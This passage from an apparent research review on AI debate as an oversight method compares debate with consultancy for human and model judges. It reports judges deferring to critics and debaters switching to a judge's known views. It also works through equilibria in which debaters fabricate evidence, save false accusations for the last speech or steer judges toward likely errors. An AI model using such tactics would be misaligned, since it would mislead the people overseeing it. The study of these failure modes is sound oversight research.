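| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by getting the judge to stop accepting wrong solutions. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues say such judges treat criticism as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify.

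The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain from listening to them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at this than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Since both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone.

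In a later account of the experiments, the team questioned how independent even the good judges were. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But the team thinks the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic's view despite instructions to verify it, which suggests that a judge can write out its own derivation and still defer to the critic.

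Following the critic was harmless here because the critic chose its own side and was not rewarded for winning. The trained critics in the mathematics experiments objected to nearly everything, so a judge that followed them would reject correct solutions. These results support asking a second model for an honest review more than they support adversarial debate.

A reader also objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject about equally often. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of them but about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. The team recalculated the results as plain accuracy and still found gains of 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings. It also added mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. But that judge scored 0.750 when it saw only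 the solution, so debate only avoided the harm done here by consultancy's one-sided advice.

In earlier experiments from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges tend to endorse a plausible argument when both debaters are wrong, and that reading a debate strengthens this tendency. A payoff table built on *QuALITY* questions would not show this error, because one debater always has the true answer.

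### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their judges began with no strong view of the question, so their results don't show whether debate works on people who do have one. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They could question GPT-4o, which played the debaters and the consultant and had access to sources.

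| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The 15-point benefit that Rahman and colleagues report for mainstream judges is the difference between debate and consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The groups differed mainly in how easily a consultant arguing without an opponent could mislead them. When a consultant argued against a correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of consultancy sessions.

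Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. In another experiment, people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which made the false statement more plausible to them.

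Human accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after a debate, but barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is large, but it started ten points below the consultancy group. If many of its first answers were guesses, guessing again would also have brought it closer to 50%. Final accuracy differed by about nine points between debate and consultancy, which could be chance in groups this small. More reassuringly, a separate group that read the debates before discussing them rose from 52% to 63%, although this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

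Reading the debate affected language models very differently. When they were given no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before reading to 90.4% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When a prompt gave Sonnet the false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Reading both sides seems to have given it more material for defending its assigned view. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

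The assigned false beliefs imitate human bias imperfectly. The prompt told the model to answer from an assigned perspective but also to revise it for good reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. The results without assigned beliefs don't have this problem, and they show that reading a debate can make a model less accurate than it was without the debate.

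### What debaters believe, and who speaks last

Experiments usually treat the debater with the false answer as the liar, but a model may believe a false answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured the models' beliefs separately. They asked four models 300 moral and political questions five times each, reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed consistent. The models then debated each other before Claude 3.5 Haiku.

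All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A less encouraging explanation is that a debater arguing for its own belief may often have been arguing for the judge's belief too. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and however they argued, so its own views probably decided many of the debates. Models with similar training are also likely to have similar moral views.

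When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this explanation, drawn from research on people, applies to AI. The two results may also differ because they came from different judges. Still, a payoff table based on ratings of argument quality, like the scores in the experiment with logos, ethos and pathos, could favour insincere arguments even if a table based on verdicts would not.

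In some debates, the experimenters gave the judge opinions opposite to the model's own and let the model choose which side to defend. Models often switched to the judge's side after reading a description of the judge, and rarely did without one. These questions have no true answers, but the behaviour is a problem for chosen-side debate, which relies on debaters choosing the truth because it is easiest to defend. Agreeing with a judge's known prejudice may be easier still. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026), models instead argued before a judge only for answers they believed, and this outperformed a single adviser.

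The second debater also won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings when it could read the first debater's speech before replying. Swapping the order and averaging the results, as is usual when filling a payoff table, stops this from favouring either prompt directly. But a debater prompted to save a false accusation for the last speech would still benefit whenever it spoke second. Having both debaters submit each round's speeches at the same time removes most of that advantage, although neither can then answer the other's final speech.

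### Where the results conflict

The studies seem to disagree about whether people or models make better judges, largely because final accuracy and improvement give different results. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. In the later study, people improved clearly after a debate, but only some of the models did. Sonnet and GPT-5.2 still ended well above the human judges because they already knew many of the answers. Improvement would matter more to a supervisor, since a judge would not have that advantage on a question beyond its knowledge.

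It is unclear why personas affected accuracy differently in the two studies. They raised it in the first, but assigned beliefs lowered it to around 50% in the second, perhaps because the second study's prompts overrode more of what the models knew. In the first study, it made little difference whether the debaters knew the judge's persona (78.5%) or not (77.3%), but those debaters could not choose their side.

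Researchers also disagree about how large the gap between judge and debaters should be. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges did better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' ability made no difference to their results. This is expected for debaters when equally able models argue against each other. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate works best at an intermediate gap, where the judge has something to learn but can still follow the argument, though its human judges, who presumably had the largest gap, don't fit this well.

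Results also conflict on whether rebuttals help. In the pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that a judge who read only the critic's first speech gave the same verdict as one who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a rebuttal improved results on programming problems and puzzles. The two experiments measured different things, since Arcadia selected among many solutions to the same problem and Elasky and colleagues classified a single solution. A rebuttal also matters more against a dishonest critic, and the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment had no reason to be dishonest.

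### Which changes to the judge would change the equilibrium

Some improvements make a judge more accurate without affecting how debaters argue. Suppose a judge learns more about the subject and therefore favours the true answer slightly more in every debate, whatever the arguments. Each prompt then wins more often with the true answer and less often, by the same amount, with the false one, so its average win rate and the equilibrium stay the same.

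The equilibrium changes only if the judge starts treating some ways of arguing differently from others, and this can make the judge less accurate. In the invented game, the equilibrium mix was 25% honest evidence, 25% authority and 50% fabrication, and the judge was right 67% of the time. Suppose a researcher trains the judge to discount claims of expertise, which lowers the authority prompt's win rate by 10 percentage points against each of the other two. Fabrication used to lose to authority but now wins 55% of those debates. It already beat honest evidence, so both debaters now always fabricate, and the judge's accuracy falls to 55%. Removing a real bias makes the judge less accurate here because authority was the only prompt that usually beat fabrication.

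Suppose she instead trains the judge to check quotations, and fabrication then does 6 points worse against each of the other strategies. Honest evidence now beats both alternatives, and accuracy rises to 85%. She could not have used the judge's error rate on a fixed set of debates to predict which change would help. She has to fill in the table again with the new judge and search for new prompts, because the change may have opened up a new way to mislead.

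Several changes from these experiments are worth testing in this way. The judge could commit to a verdict before reading the critic, which might stop it from adopting the critic's view. An oracle could report whether a statement is relevant to the question as well as whether it is true, which would reduce the reward for irrelevant facts. Several judges could vote independently, with votes weighted by confidence. With that procedure, the accuracy of groups of people rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, whereas requiring three copies of Sonnet to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

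A more radical change would be to give the debaters a different goal. In another 2026 experiment, models worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence for it. Non-expert judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But this relies on the models cooperating. A model still rewarded for having its own answer accepted could gain by steering the discussion towards a point the judge was likely to get wrong. The payoff table would then need to include prompts for this strategy.
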